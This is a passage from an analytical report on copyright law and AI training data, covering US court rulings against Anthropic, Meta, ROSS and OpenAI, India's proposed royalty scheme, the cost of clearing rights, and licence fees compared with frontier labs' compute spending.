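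In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books for a very different purpose than their authors did. The writers did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. They feared a flood of competing works, but Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He ruled that scanning the printed books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones. Downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, and buying a copy later would not undo the infringement.

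Under this ruling a developer can buy a used novel for a few dollars and train on it without the novelist's permission, and the novelist earns nothing from the sale. Either form of mandatory licensing would require much more of developers. The case also produced rare evidence of what a leading lab expected from acquiring books lawfully. Alsup quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later avoided most of the slog by buying and scanning books without licensing them.

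The piracy ruling exposed Anthropic to very large damages. US law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proof of any loss. For the list of books the parties eventually drew up, that range runs from about $360 million to $72 billion. Alsup had let the three writers sue on behalf of all the owners and had set a trial for December 2025, but Anthropic settled in August.

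| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Total | $1.5 billion, plus interest on the later payments |
| Works | 482,460 books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror |
| Sum per work | About $3,100 before lawyers' fees and costs, usually rounded to $3,000 |
| Claims released | Past copying of the listed books, including for training, up to 25 August 2025 |
| Claims kept | Anything Anthropic does later, anything its models output, and all books not on the list |
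| Files | Anthropic destroys the pirated files but keeps its models |
| Payment dates | $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 2026 and $450 million by September 2027 |

The list is much shorter than seven million because many files were duplicates and a book counted only if its owner had registered the copyright in time. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that final approval came in July 2026. On that timetable, $1.05 billion was due by late September 2026.

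The settlement gives Anthropic no permission for future training. Anthropic said it had not trained any commercially released model on files from the two pirate libraries, so the money is closer to a penalty for piracy than to a fee for training.

### Competition from AI-written books

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Chhabria, a judge in the same court, ruled on a lawsuit that thirteen writers, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had brought against Meta. Meta had also used pirated books, but it had first tried to license some. According to Chhabria's opinion, Meta's staff discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers generally did not hold the right to license books for AI training because the individual authors had kept it. Meta gave up and turned to the pirate libraries.

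Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but thought Alsup had brushed aside the harm to authors. A model trained on thousands of romance novels can help people produce large numbers of new ones, which could take sales from existing authors without copying a sentence. Chhabria called this market dilution and expected it to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. It would probably do less harm to famous novelists, whose readers may stay loyal, than to unknown writers still trying to find readers.

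Meta still won, because the thirteen writers offered almost no evidence of dilution. They argued instead that Llama, Meta's model, could reproduce their text, though tests never got more than 50 words of it. They also argued that they had lost licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count.

If other judges follow Chhabria, whether a developer needs a licence will depend on how its model affects sales of the books it was trained on. Nobody can know that before the model exists, so the developer would have to guess, and its guess could easily differ between cookery books and spy novels. This rule is less predictable than either kind of mandatory licensing, and it could produce some of the same caution while authors receive nothing.

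### What the Third Circuit decided

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is the first ruling on AI training from a US appeals court. The court's stated holding is narrower than some reports suggest. Mills, for example, writes that training is not fair use if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each decision. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from the decisions, which nobody owns. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused ROSS a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. ROSS then hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The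 writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the passages graded great were mostly the ones Westlaw had linked to the same headnote.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, the court held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of 2,243 of them was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judge noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. ROSS had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

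The reasoning could still matter to frontier developers. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a consultant's detailed reading of the opinion, Brinsa (2026) explains that ROSS called its copying an intermediate step because users never saw a headnote. The court looked at the finished product. Westlaw and ROSS both helped people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but that did not help its case, because each headnote was a complete work and ROSS had not needed any of them. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying", unlike necessity, and ROSS could have written its own questions from ten million free court decisions.

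That sentence makes the factual dispute over whether developers need the unlicensed web legally relevant. Developers can claim necessity by saying that nothing can replace it, while owners can argue that developers copy for convenience because models could manage without it. Both sides therefore have another legal reason to exaggerate, besides the dispute over whether a licensing market exists. The necessity argument is stronger for a frontier model than it was for ROSS, which had an obvious substitute.

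In June, ROSS's lawyer told the Third Circuit judges that the ruling under appeal "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Brinsa reports that ROSS also warned of stalled AI development. The court affirmed the ruling despite these arguments.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) argues that the court's reasoning should worry generative AI defendants. Its publisher, the Copyright Alliance, represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright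 lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately. A newspaper might argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with it as ROSS competed with Westlaw. A novelist would find that argument much harder to make, and someone whose old forum posts helped a model learn grammar would find it harder still.

### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

Copyright owners say that developers who train without paying deprive them of licence fees, and that this loss counts as market harm, the fourth fair use factor. Developers reply that this argument is circular. An owner can demand a fee only if the use is not fair, so a judge who counts the missing fee as harm has already assumed that the use is unfair. The same logic would defeat every fair use defence, since a critic who quotes a novel could always have paid for the quotation.

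Alsup and Chhabria both accepted the developers' reply. Chhabria reasoned that fees for a transformative use can't count, because otherwise the fourth factor would favour the owner every time. Stephanos Bibas, the judge whose decision the Third Circuit affirmed, had reached the opposite conclusion in February 2025, when he wrote, "The effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough." Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticises that passage. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that Bibas faulted ROSS for not showing that no such market could arise. Any developer would find that hard to prove, and each new licensing deal makes it harder.

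Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that Thomson Reuters complained of lost licensing revenue for training data. But if Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, it had chosen to forgo ROSS's fees. It could have lost fees only from other buyers, who might have paid less once they saw a competitor copying for free.

In 1994 the federal appeals court for New York, where the OpenAI cases are pending, had to decide whether lost licence fees count against a claim of fair use. Scientists at the oil company Texaco were photocopying journal articles, and the Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for that. The court counted the lost fees, but only because the market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 2006 the same court refused to count them when a publisher had reprinted Grateful Dead concert posters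 in a history of the band. It held that an owner cannot claim a market for transformative uses simply by offering to sell licences. Under these two decisions, whether lost fees for AI training count depends largely on whether training is transformative. The U.S. Copyright Office puts more weight on whether licences are available, and would count lost fees where a market exists or is likely to develop.

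If courts counted lost licensing fees as harm, each deal a developer signed would be evidence that a market exists, which would weaken its defence for everything it had not licensed. A cautious lawyer might advise against paying a small publisher, or suggest calling the payment a fee for access. The voluntary market might therefore grow more slowly, at least until the courts settled the matter.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

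The largest pending test is a group of suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued both companies that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen similar cases to one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide by summary judgment, without a trial, whether the training was fair use. He had not ruled by mid-November, when Hendrix described the case.

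The news publishers filed a reply to OpenAI and Microsoft on 23 October. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they deny having given an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from someone's conduct. They also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article to answer a user's question.

Judge Stein could treat training and retrieval differently. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, urged roughly that, telling the court that the training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not. A ruling along those lines would make chatbots less useful for following the news, or more expensive to run. It would have little effect on the pace of frontier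 AI, because developers could train as before.

The US government has backed the developers, telling Stein that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, by Rijo's figure, and want damages for each article. At the legal minimum of $750 each, that would come to $8.1 billion. The total could be much lower, because these damages are available only for works that the owner registered in time, and a court may treat articles that appeared together as one work. It could also be far higher if a jury found that OpenAI had infringed wilfully.

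### Whether the suits have slowed anyone

One developer, ROSS, closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of a lawsuit Thomson Reuters had filed in 2020. The appeals court ruled five years later. The suit therefore ended the company's work long before any judge had decided whether the training was legal, and would have done so even if ROSS had eventually won. But ROSS was a small company facing a rich competitor over its only product, so its case is a poor guide to what happens to OpenAI or Google.

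The large labs have faced more than 100 copyright cases, and their models have improved quickly throughout. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, a year after the Authors Guild sued, then GPT-5 in August 2025 and several stronger models since. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that the length of software task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. That trend shows no visible slowdown after the first big suits over generative AI in late 2022.

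A small delay would not show up in figures like these, though. If task length doubles every seven months, a one-month delay would make the tasks about 9% shorter at any given date, and METR's estimates for individual models are far less precise than that. Investment in AI also grew rapidly over the same years, which could have hidden a delay.

The lawsuits did create extra work for the labs. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and it later had to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Staff had to build systems to do this, though probably not the researchers who design new models. Litigation has also changed some products outside the frontier labs. Udio, a start-up that generates songs, settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and immediately stopped letting users download their songs while it prepared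 a licensed service.

These cases don't test mandatory licensing, because the large labs kept training on unlicensed works throughout. They never had to clear the rights to the web or find out how their models would perform without it. The record does suggest that legal fees, legal uncertainty and even a billion-dollar settlement are not enough to stop a well-funded lab when they come years after training. That is mildly reassuring about a statutory licence, which would also charge labs without removing any data, though the charges would recur. The cases provide almost no evidence about the effects of consent licensing.

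### What an injunction would change

Damages let a developer keep its model and pay for what it did. An injunction, a court order to stop, could bar it from using the model or from training on the works again. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described this as the difference between liability rules, under which anyone may take something and pay a price the state sets, and property rules, under which the owner must agree first. Damages work somewhat like a statutory licence whose price nobody knows in advance, while an injunction works like consent licensing, except that it arrives after the developer has built the model.

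An injunction issued after training gives owners a great deal of leverage. Suppose a developer would need three months and $50 million to retrain a model without a certain novel. Even if the novel added almost nothing to the model, its author could ask for nearly $50 million not to enforce the injunction. A developer who had asked for permission before training could have left the book out. If thousands of owners held such injunctions, the developer might prefer to withdraw the model and start again, which would cause a delay at least as long as the new training run.

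Judges have reasons to avoid granting injunctions. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision involving eBay, an owner who wants one has to show harm that money cannot repair, and the judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. A publisher that has sold training licences to five developers can cite those sales as evidence of a market, which helps it argue against fair use, but it will then struggle to show that money cannot repair the harm.

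Copyright owners can also ask courts to order a model destroyed. The New York Times wants OpenAI to destroy models built with its articles, according to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024). US law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, but it is unclear whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Courts in Munich and London gave different answers in November 2025. In a 2021 case outside copyright, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

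Destroying only the models that the Times first sued over would barely slow OpenAI, which removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. Litigation takes so long that the disputed model is usually obsolete before a court rules. An order would do much more damage if it also covered synthetic data that the old models had produced, or newer models trained on the same articles. The lab might then lose several years' work at once while its rivals kept theirs.

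In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled for freelance writers whose articles newspapers, including the New York Times, had put into electronic databases without permission. The court said that the ruling need not lead to an injunction, and that the parties, the courts or Congress could find a way to keep the articles available and pay the writers. But the Times began removing about 115,000 freelance articles from the databases, and the writers waited until 2014 for a court to approve an $18 million settlement.

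## How licensing schemes would work, and where the time would go

A licensing law can set conditions that a developer has to meet before training a model, whereas courts act after training. Licensing schemes differ mainly in how much the developer has to do before training starts.

### What a developer must do before training

The simplest arrangement is a deal between one developer and one owner. The developer finds out who holds the right to license AI training, agrees on a price, a duration and the permitted uses, and collects the files. With a large publisher, this can take many months and still fail. The New York Times opened talks with Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023, reached no agreement, and sued them that December. India's industry department, DPIIT, thinks the internet may hold works by a billion different owners. A developer that signed a thousand contracts a day would need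 more than 2,700 years to sign with them all.

A collecting society's voluntary blanket licence replaces many of those contracts with one. The society first gets its members' permission to license AI training, which their older agreements may not mention. It then sets a tariff, and any developer can sign. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, began offering such a licence in September 2025. The developer's part is quick once the society is ready, but many kinds of work have no society. India's four registered societies cover recordings, films, songs and screenplays, so none of them could license a novel or a news archive.

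Extended collective licensing fills some of these gaps, because the society's licence also covers non-members. Norway's National Library put about 250,000 books online this way, through an agreement with a society called Kopinor, without asking each author. Somebody still has to look for the missing owners, but the search can happen after the copying instead of before it. The European Broadcasting Union, whose advice DPIIT summarises, thinks the society should do the searching and set the owners' money aside for some years.

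A developer would still need a licence from a separate collecting society for each kind of work, so a model trained on text, music and video might need several. DPIIT's committee shared ICLE's worry about monopoly, because a society could charge too much or refuse to license. Developers would then be waiting for one society instead of millions of individual owners.

Under a statutory licence, the developer only has to meet whatever conditions the legislature attaches, such as getting its copies lawfully.

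| Design | What the developer does first | Works whose owners nobody can find | What could hold up training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral deals | Finds each owner and agrees terms | Stay out | Failed talks and unanswered letters |
| Voluntary blanket licence | Signs with each society | Stay out | Missing or unprepared societies |
| Extended collective licence | Signs with each society and removes works whose owners opted out | Come in | A society that refuses or asks too much |
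| Statutory licence | Meets the conditions in the law | Come in | The conditions themselves |

### What it costs to find an owner

The best evidence on clearance costs comes from libraries that wanted to digitise their collections. They often found orphan works, which are still in copyright but have owners nobody can identify or locate. In a 2010 study for the European Commission, Anna Vuopala estimated that Europe had about 3 million orphan books, or 13% of all books in copyright, and called this figure conservative. She also reported that clearing the rights could cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the works.

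Barbara Stratton's *Seeking New Landscapes*, a 2011 study for the British Library, found that staff spent an average of four hours per book on a diligent search for the copyright owner, in a sample of 140 books published since 1870. At that speed, the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement would take about 1.9 million hours, or more than a thousand years of one person's work. A lab could hire a thousand searchers and finish in about a year. At $50 an hour, their wages would total less than $100 million, which a leading lab could absorb much more easily than a year's delay.

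Better records make the search much faster. Stratton's team also tried ARROW, a system that pooled the records of libraries, publishers and collecting societies, and needed less than five minutes per book. At that rate, the same half a million books would take one person about 22 years, or a few hundred people a month. AI agents could presumably do much of this work today.

Asking for many works at once helps even more. Denise Troll Covey, a librarian at Carnegie Mellon University, found that permission cost about $78 a title when her staff asked for one book at a time, but about 69 cents when they asked publishers for lists of out-of-print titles. Large websites can offer a similar saving. Reddit's terms let it license its users' posts, so one contract covers millions of writers.

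These savings don't apply to every work. A book has a title page and usually a publisher, while a personal blog may have only a nickname and an email address that no longer works. Finding owners faster also doesn't make them more likely to reply.

### When clearance would delay training

Clearance delays a training run only if it takes longer than everything else the developer has to do. Labs already spend months getting ready for a large run, because they have to install chips, filter text and test smaller models. Suppose this preparation takes P months and clearance takes L months. If the developer does both at the same time, the start slips by

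max(0, L − P).

If clearing rights takes nine months and runs alongside six months of preparation, training starts three months late. If the legislature gave two years' notice, developers might finish clearing rights before the rule took effect, and training would start on time.

The developer also has some control over L, because it can stop waiting at any point and train on whatever it has cleared. Replies from big publishers and platforms would probably cover a lot of text early, while later months would bring in smaller and less willing owners. A lab in a race would not wait long for them. So strict consent licensing would probably cause a limited delay and then a lasting loss of data, and the loss could matter more than the delay.

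Later models could use the same licences, so developers would clear most of the existing material only once. They would have to clear it repeatedly if owners licensed one model at a time or insisted on short terms. A developer with a three-year licence for a newspaper archive would have to renegotiate every three years, and by then the newspaper would know how much the developer relied on the archive.

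### India's plan in detail

The content industry's representatives all told DPIIT's committee that they wanted voluntary licensing. The committee thought this would take too long and cost too much, especially for start-ups. But it also doubted that an ordinary statutory licence would work. India already has one for broadcasting, where setting a rate takes years and the broadcaster has to identify, notify and pay each owner. The committee's plan tries to keep the automatic permission that a statutory licence gives and remove those two problems.

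1. The developer gets lawful access to the works. It can't break through technical protection or read behind a paywall without paying for entry.
2. It trains. It needs no further permission, it pays nothing for the training itself, and owners can't refuse.
3. It files a form that lists the kinds of work it used, where they came from and whether they were, for example, news or literature.
4. Once it sells the AI system, it pays a percentage of the revenue each year to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training.
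5. The collective divides the money among classes of work according to how much the developer used each class. A society for each class then pays owners who have registered their works, including those who are not its members.

A government-appointed committee would set the percentage. It would include officials, legal, economic and technical experts, and one member each from the collective and the developers. It would review the rate every three years, and either side could challenge the rate in court. DPIIT's committee chose a flat percentage because it found no reliable way to measure what each work contributes to a complex model, but it did not propose a figure. One precedent it cites is a decision that made Indian radio stations pay 2% of their advertising revenue for recorded music.

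Because the charge would fall on worldwide revenue, a developer couldn't avoid it by training abroad and selling in India. The charge could shrink if the developer had used some proprietary material, meaning its own content or content it had bought for training. The annual royalty would then be

royalty = N × s × G,

where N is the official rate, s is the share of training data that is not proprietary, and G is gross worldwide revenue from the system. Take an invented rate of 2%, a developer with $10 billion in revenue, and a training set that is three-quarters non-proprietary. The developer owes $150 million. If 60% of the royalty goes to text and owners have registered 30 million texts, an equal split gives each text $3 a year. The societies could also pay more for popular or prize-winning works.

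The timing of the payment is the part of the plan that matters most for the pace of AI development. A start-up could train its first model before it owed anything. A lab that used a model only for its own research would apparently owe nothing for it, because the model would bring in no revenue. The IT ministry, which supported the plan, suggested exempting developers below some level of revenue. The committee refused, on the grounds that a percentage of a small revenue is already small.

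CCIA objected to the back payments, but the committee argues that without them, newcomers would bear a cost that established companies had escaped. The payments are the plan's harshest feature for the leading labs, which set their budgets without expecting them, but they wouldn't force a lab to retrain any models.

The opt-out exception that Nasscom proposed in its dissent would also protect developers who didn't know a source was infringing. In one respect it would require more work before training than the majority's plan, because developers would have to find and remove every work whose owner had opted out.

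Other critics doubt that the money would reach creators. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) cites an Indian labour welfare fund that holds 52 billion rupees that officials collected but did not pay out. The institute also objects to letting one official body set a price that buyers and sellers could discover themselves. If the collective failed to pay creators, they would suffer, but training would go on as before.

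The plan has stalled. DPIIT's committee promised a second paper, on who owns the output of AI models, and the government was likely to amend the Copyright Act after that, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the paper was due by February and still not ready in October.

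The Delhi High Court has made the plan less urgent for developers. In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, and took the provisional view that training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, India's narrower counterpart to fair use. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls it the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright. The judge thought it "economically unviable" to build a language model that needed licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That is a good argument against bilateral deals but a weak one against the committee's plan, because a developer would deal with a single body. Still, OpenAI now has less reason to accept any charge, since it may turn out to owe nothing.

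### How a statutory licence could still cost time

Disputes over the rate are almost certain and can last for years. In the United States, three copyright royalty judges set what streaming services pay songwriters. In 2016 they began work on the rates for 2018 to 2022, and they announced a decision in January 2018. Spotify, Amazon and others appealed, a court sent the decision back to the judges in 2020, and they ruled again in July 2022, six months before the period ended. The services could stream the songs throughout and settle the difference later, so the dispute didn't affect listeners.

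The same would be true of AI training if the law let developers start before anyone had set the rate. Even then, a developer with $20 billion in revenue that expected a rate between 1% and 5% would expect to owe between $200 million and $1 billion. A cautious developer would keep the full $1 billion in reserve and spend less on chips until the rate was set.

India's disclosure form looks easy to fill in, since it asks for categories and sources, not a list of works. Measuring how much the developer used each class of work is the hard part. A novel takes up about a megabyte and a film several gigabytes, so splitting royalties by file size would give film owners nearly all the money. If synthetic data counted as proprietary, a developer could halve its royalty by adding as much machine-written text as it had human text. Owners would surely object, and auditors would want to see the training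 records.

Audits happen after training, but developers would have to start keeping the records beforehand. Under the Indian plan, if an owner sues a developer for non-payment and the developer says it used only its own material, the developer has to prove it. Labs already track their datasets closely to see what improves a model, so the extra work is probably modest for them. The work would be harder for a small company that builds on somebody else's model and has never seen the original data.

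The lawful-access condition could cause much more trouble. It makes sense as a rule against piracy, but it may also let owners withhold their work despite the statutory licence. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. If such a block counts as technical protection, a website's owner can keep its new pages out of training or charge for access. Developers would then need bilateral deals again for much of the new web. They could still use lawful copies they already held, so the problem would grow as those copies aged.

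Legislators could avoid this by treating any page the public can read for free as lawfully accessible to crawlers. That would anger owners, who would lose the last control the licence had left them.

India's committee also chose not to rule out injunctions. A developer that refuses to pay or trains on pirated copies could still face one, but developers can avoid that risk by following the rules.

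### Proposals in other countries

The European Union is the most active of the other large jurisdictions. In March, the Parliament voted to urge new rules, though it could not impose them (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission, which drafts EU laws, then asked copyright owners and AI companies for their views by 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

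Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, reports that Germany and 14 other states, including France, Poland and Spain, asked the Commission on 20 November for a legislative proposal as soon as possible. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) counted 13 states in early December that supported a call to make AI companies pay creators. The Commission had not yet proposed a law.

Germany's idea is unusual because it would base payment on what a model produces. According to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026), developers would pay when AI output competes directly with human work. Owners who allow training would receive royalties through collecting societies, and owners who opt out would negotiate their own licences. Developers could train on the work of participating owners without waiting, but opt-outs would bring back bilateral deals. More owners would opt out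 if more of them expected to do better alone. Germany has not settled how to calculate the fee or what "direct competition" means.

Some Europeans would rather avoid individual negotiation. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot reach most of the content in a training set, because the deals are between the largest developers and the largest owners. It proposes collective payment instead. Mistral, a French AI developer, had called for a European content levy earlier that year, so at least one company that trains large models seems to prefer paying a predictable levy to searching for owners.

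Britain is further from a decision. In March 2026 its government stopped favouring the copyright exception but did not choose a replacement, so a company that wants to train commercially there still has to get licences or risk a lawsuit.

Brazil's bill 2338 comes closer to consent licensing. It would let owners forbid the use of their works and would make commercial developers pay for the works they use, in amounts that depend partly on the developer's size. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, which also has to approve it, had not voted by the end of 2025.

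The strictest of these proposals is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in July 2025. It would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without the owner's express prior consent, and let owners sue those that did. A milder bill from Senator Peter Welch, the TRAIN Act, would only help owners find out whether a developer had used their works. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

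## What training data costs beside compute

Licence fees slow a lab only if they use up money it would have spent on research, so it makes sense to compare them with the compute bill. Nobody has licensed a whole frontier training set, so there is no market price. The fees can be estimated from what developers pay owners now, from a royalty on a lab's revenue, or from the cost of paying people to write the text again. The estimates range from a few hundred million dollars a year to a single bill of about $24 billion.

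### What a leading lab spends

Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. It published them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue was $16.286 billion.

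Anthropic then spent more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese business news report, puts its compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's 2023 total at $433 million. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

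OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. About half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

Even the largest copyright payment is small beside these sums. Cape Fear Advisors also cites a SpaceX filing that shows Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month under a contract for computing capacity. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors would cover 1.2 months of that contract. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by November there were two SpaceX agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. At that rate, the settlement would cover about fifteen days.

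Published breakdowns of AI lab budgets are rare, and the best available one has no line for data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, compiled this breakdown, which covers Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that listed their shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
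| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | Counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

The bottom two rows presumably include any spending on data, along with salaries, rent, legal fees and advertising, so the table doesn't show whether MiniMax spent a lot on data or almost nothing. The Anthropic column is based on press reports from before the company published its accounts, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative.

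Labs pay heavily for data they cannot scrape. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade examples for AI developers, took in more than $1 billion in 2024. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. A billion-dollar data bill would therefore not be new for a frontier lab, though paying that much for web pages would be.

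### What owners charge now

Most licensing contracts are secret, but company accounts and news reports have revealed the approximate value of some of the larger ones.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal | About $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |
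| Reddit | Google | Forum posts | About $60 million a year |
| Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis | Microsoft and others | Academic books and journals | More than $75 million in 2024 |
| Wiley | Several developers | Academic and professional books | About $40 million in the year to April 2025 |
| Shutterstock | Several developers | Photographs and video | $104 million in 2023 |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Older non-fiction books | $5,000 a title for three years |

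These deals come to roughly $350 million a year, excluding HarperCollins, which disclosed no total. The figures are from different years and leave out many other deals, so the real total is certainly higher. Still, several buyers share that $350 million, and Anthropic alone spends as much on compute in a little over three days.

These totals are a poor guide to what a mandate would cost. They make the price of training look too high because some of the money pays for other things, such as the right to show news articles in a chatbot's answers. Uncertainty over fair use probably has a larger effect in the opposite direction. As long as developers have a good chance of winning on fair use, a publisher that asks too much may get nothing, so it accepts less than it would if the law required a licence.

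Prices for single works vary widely. Reddit told investors in 2024 that its site held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments, so Google's $60 million a year comes to about a third of a cent per post or comment. Photobucket, a photo-sharing site, told Reuters that year that it was discussing prices between 5 cents and $1 a photo. In the same article, Defined.ai, a data broker, put the going rate for text at a tenth of a cent per word.

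The cost of licensing a whole training set depends heavily on the price assumed per word. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11.25 trillion words. At a tenth of a cent per word, that text would cost about $11 billion. HarperCollins' price of $5,000 for a book of 75,000 words is nearly 7 cents a word, which would bring the total to $750 billion. The second figure is absurd as a forecast because it applies the price of a carefully edited book to the whole web, including old forum posts that nobody would pay that much for.

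A developer can also license only good books at the HarperCollins price. A million of them would cost $5 billion for three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. The annual cost is 4% of Anthropic's current compute spending, and the books would provide 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of a training set the size of Llama 3's.

### The price of a copy without a licence

The cheapest lawful way to get books in the United States has been to buy them second-hand and scan them. Used books bought in bulk cost a few dollars each, and scanning services charge around $1 per hundred pages if they are allowed to cut off the binding. With a little added for freight and sorting, a reasonable guess for the total is $10 a book. The Washington Post reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, which fits that guess.

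At $10 each, a million books would cost $10 million, compared with $5 billion at HarperCollins' price. In 2010 Google counted about 130 million different books in the world. Many are rare, so a lab couldn't buy them all for $10 each. If it could, it would get about 13 trillion tokens for $1.3 billion, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks.

A licence to train on a book adds roughly $5,000 to the $10 cost of a copy. Under consent licensing, the developer would have to pay for both. Under a statutory licence that requires lawful access, the developer would still pay $10 for the copy but would pay the official rate instead of the $5,000.

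### A share of revenue

Under a plan like India's, the bill depends on the lab's revenue, not how much text it uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, a 1% royalty would cost $0.7 billion a year, a 5% royalty $3.4 billion, and a 20% royalty $13.4 billion.

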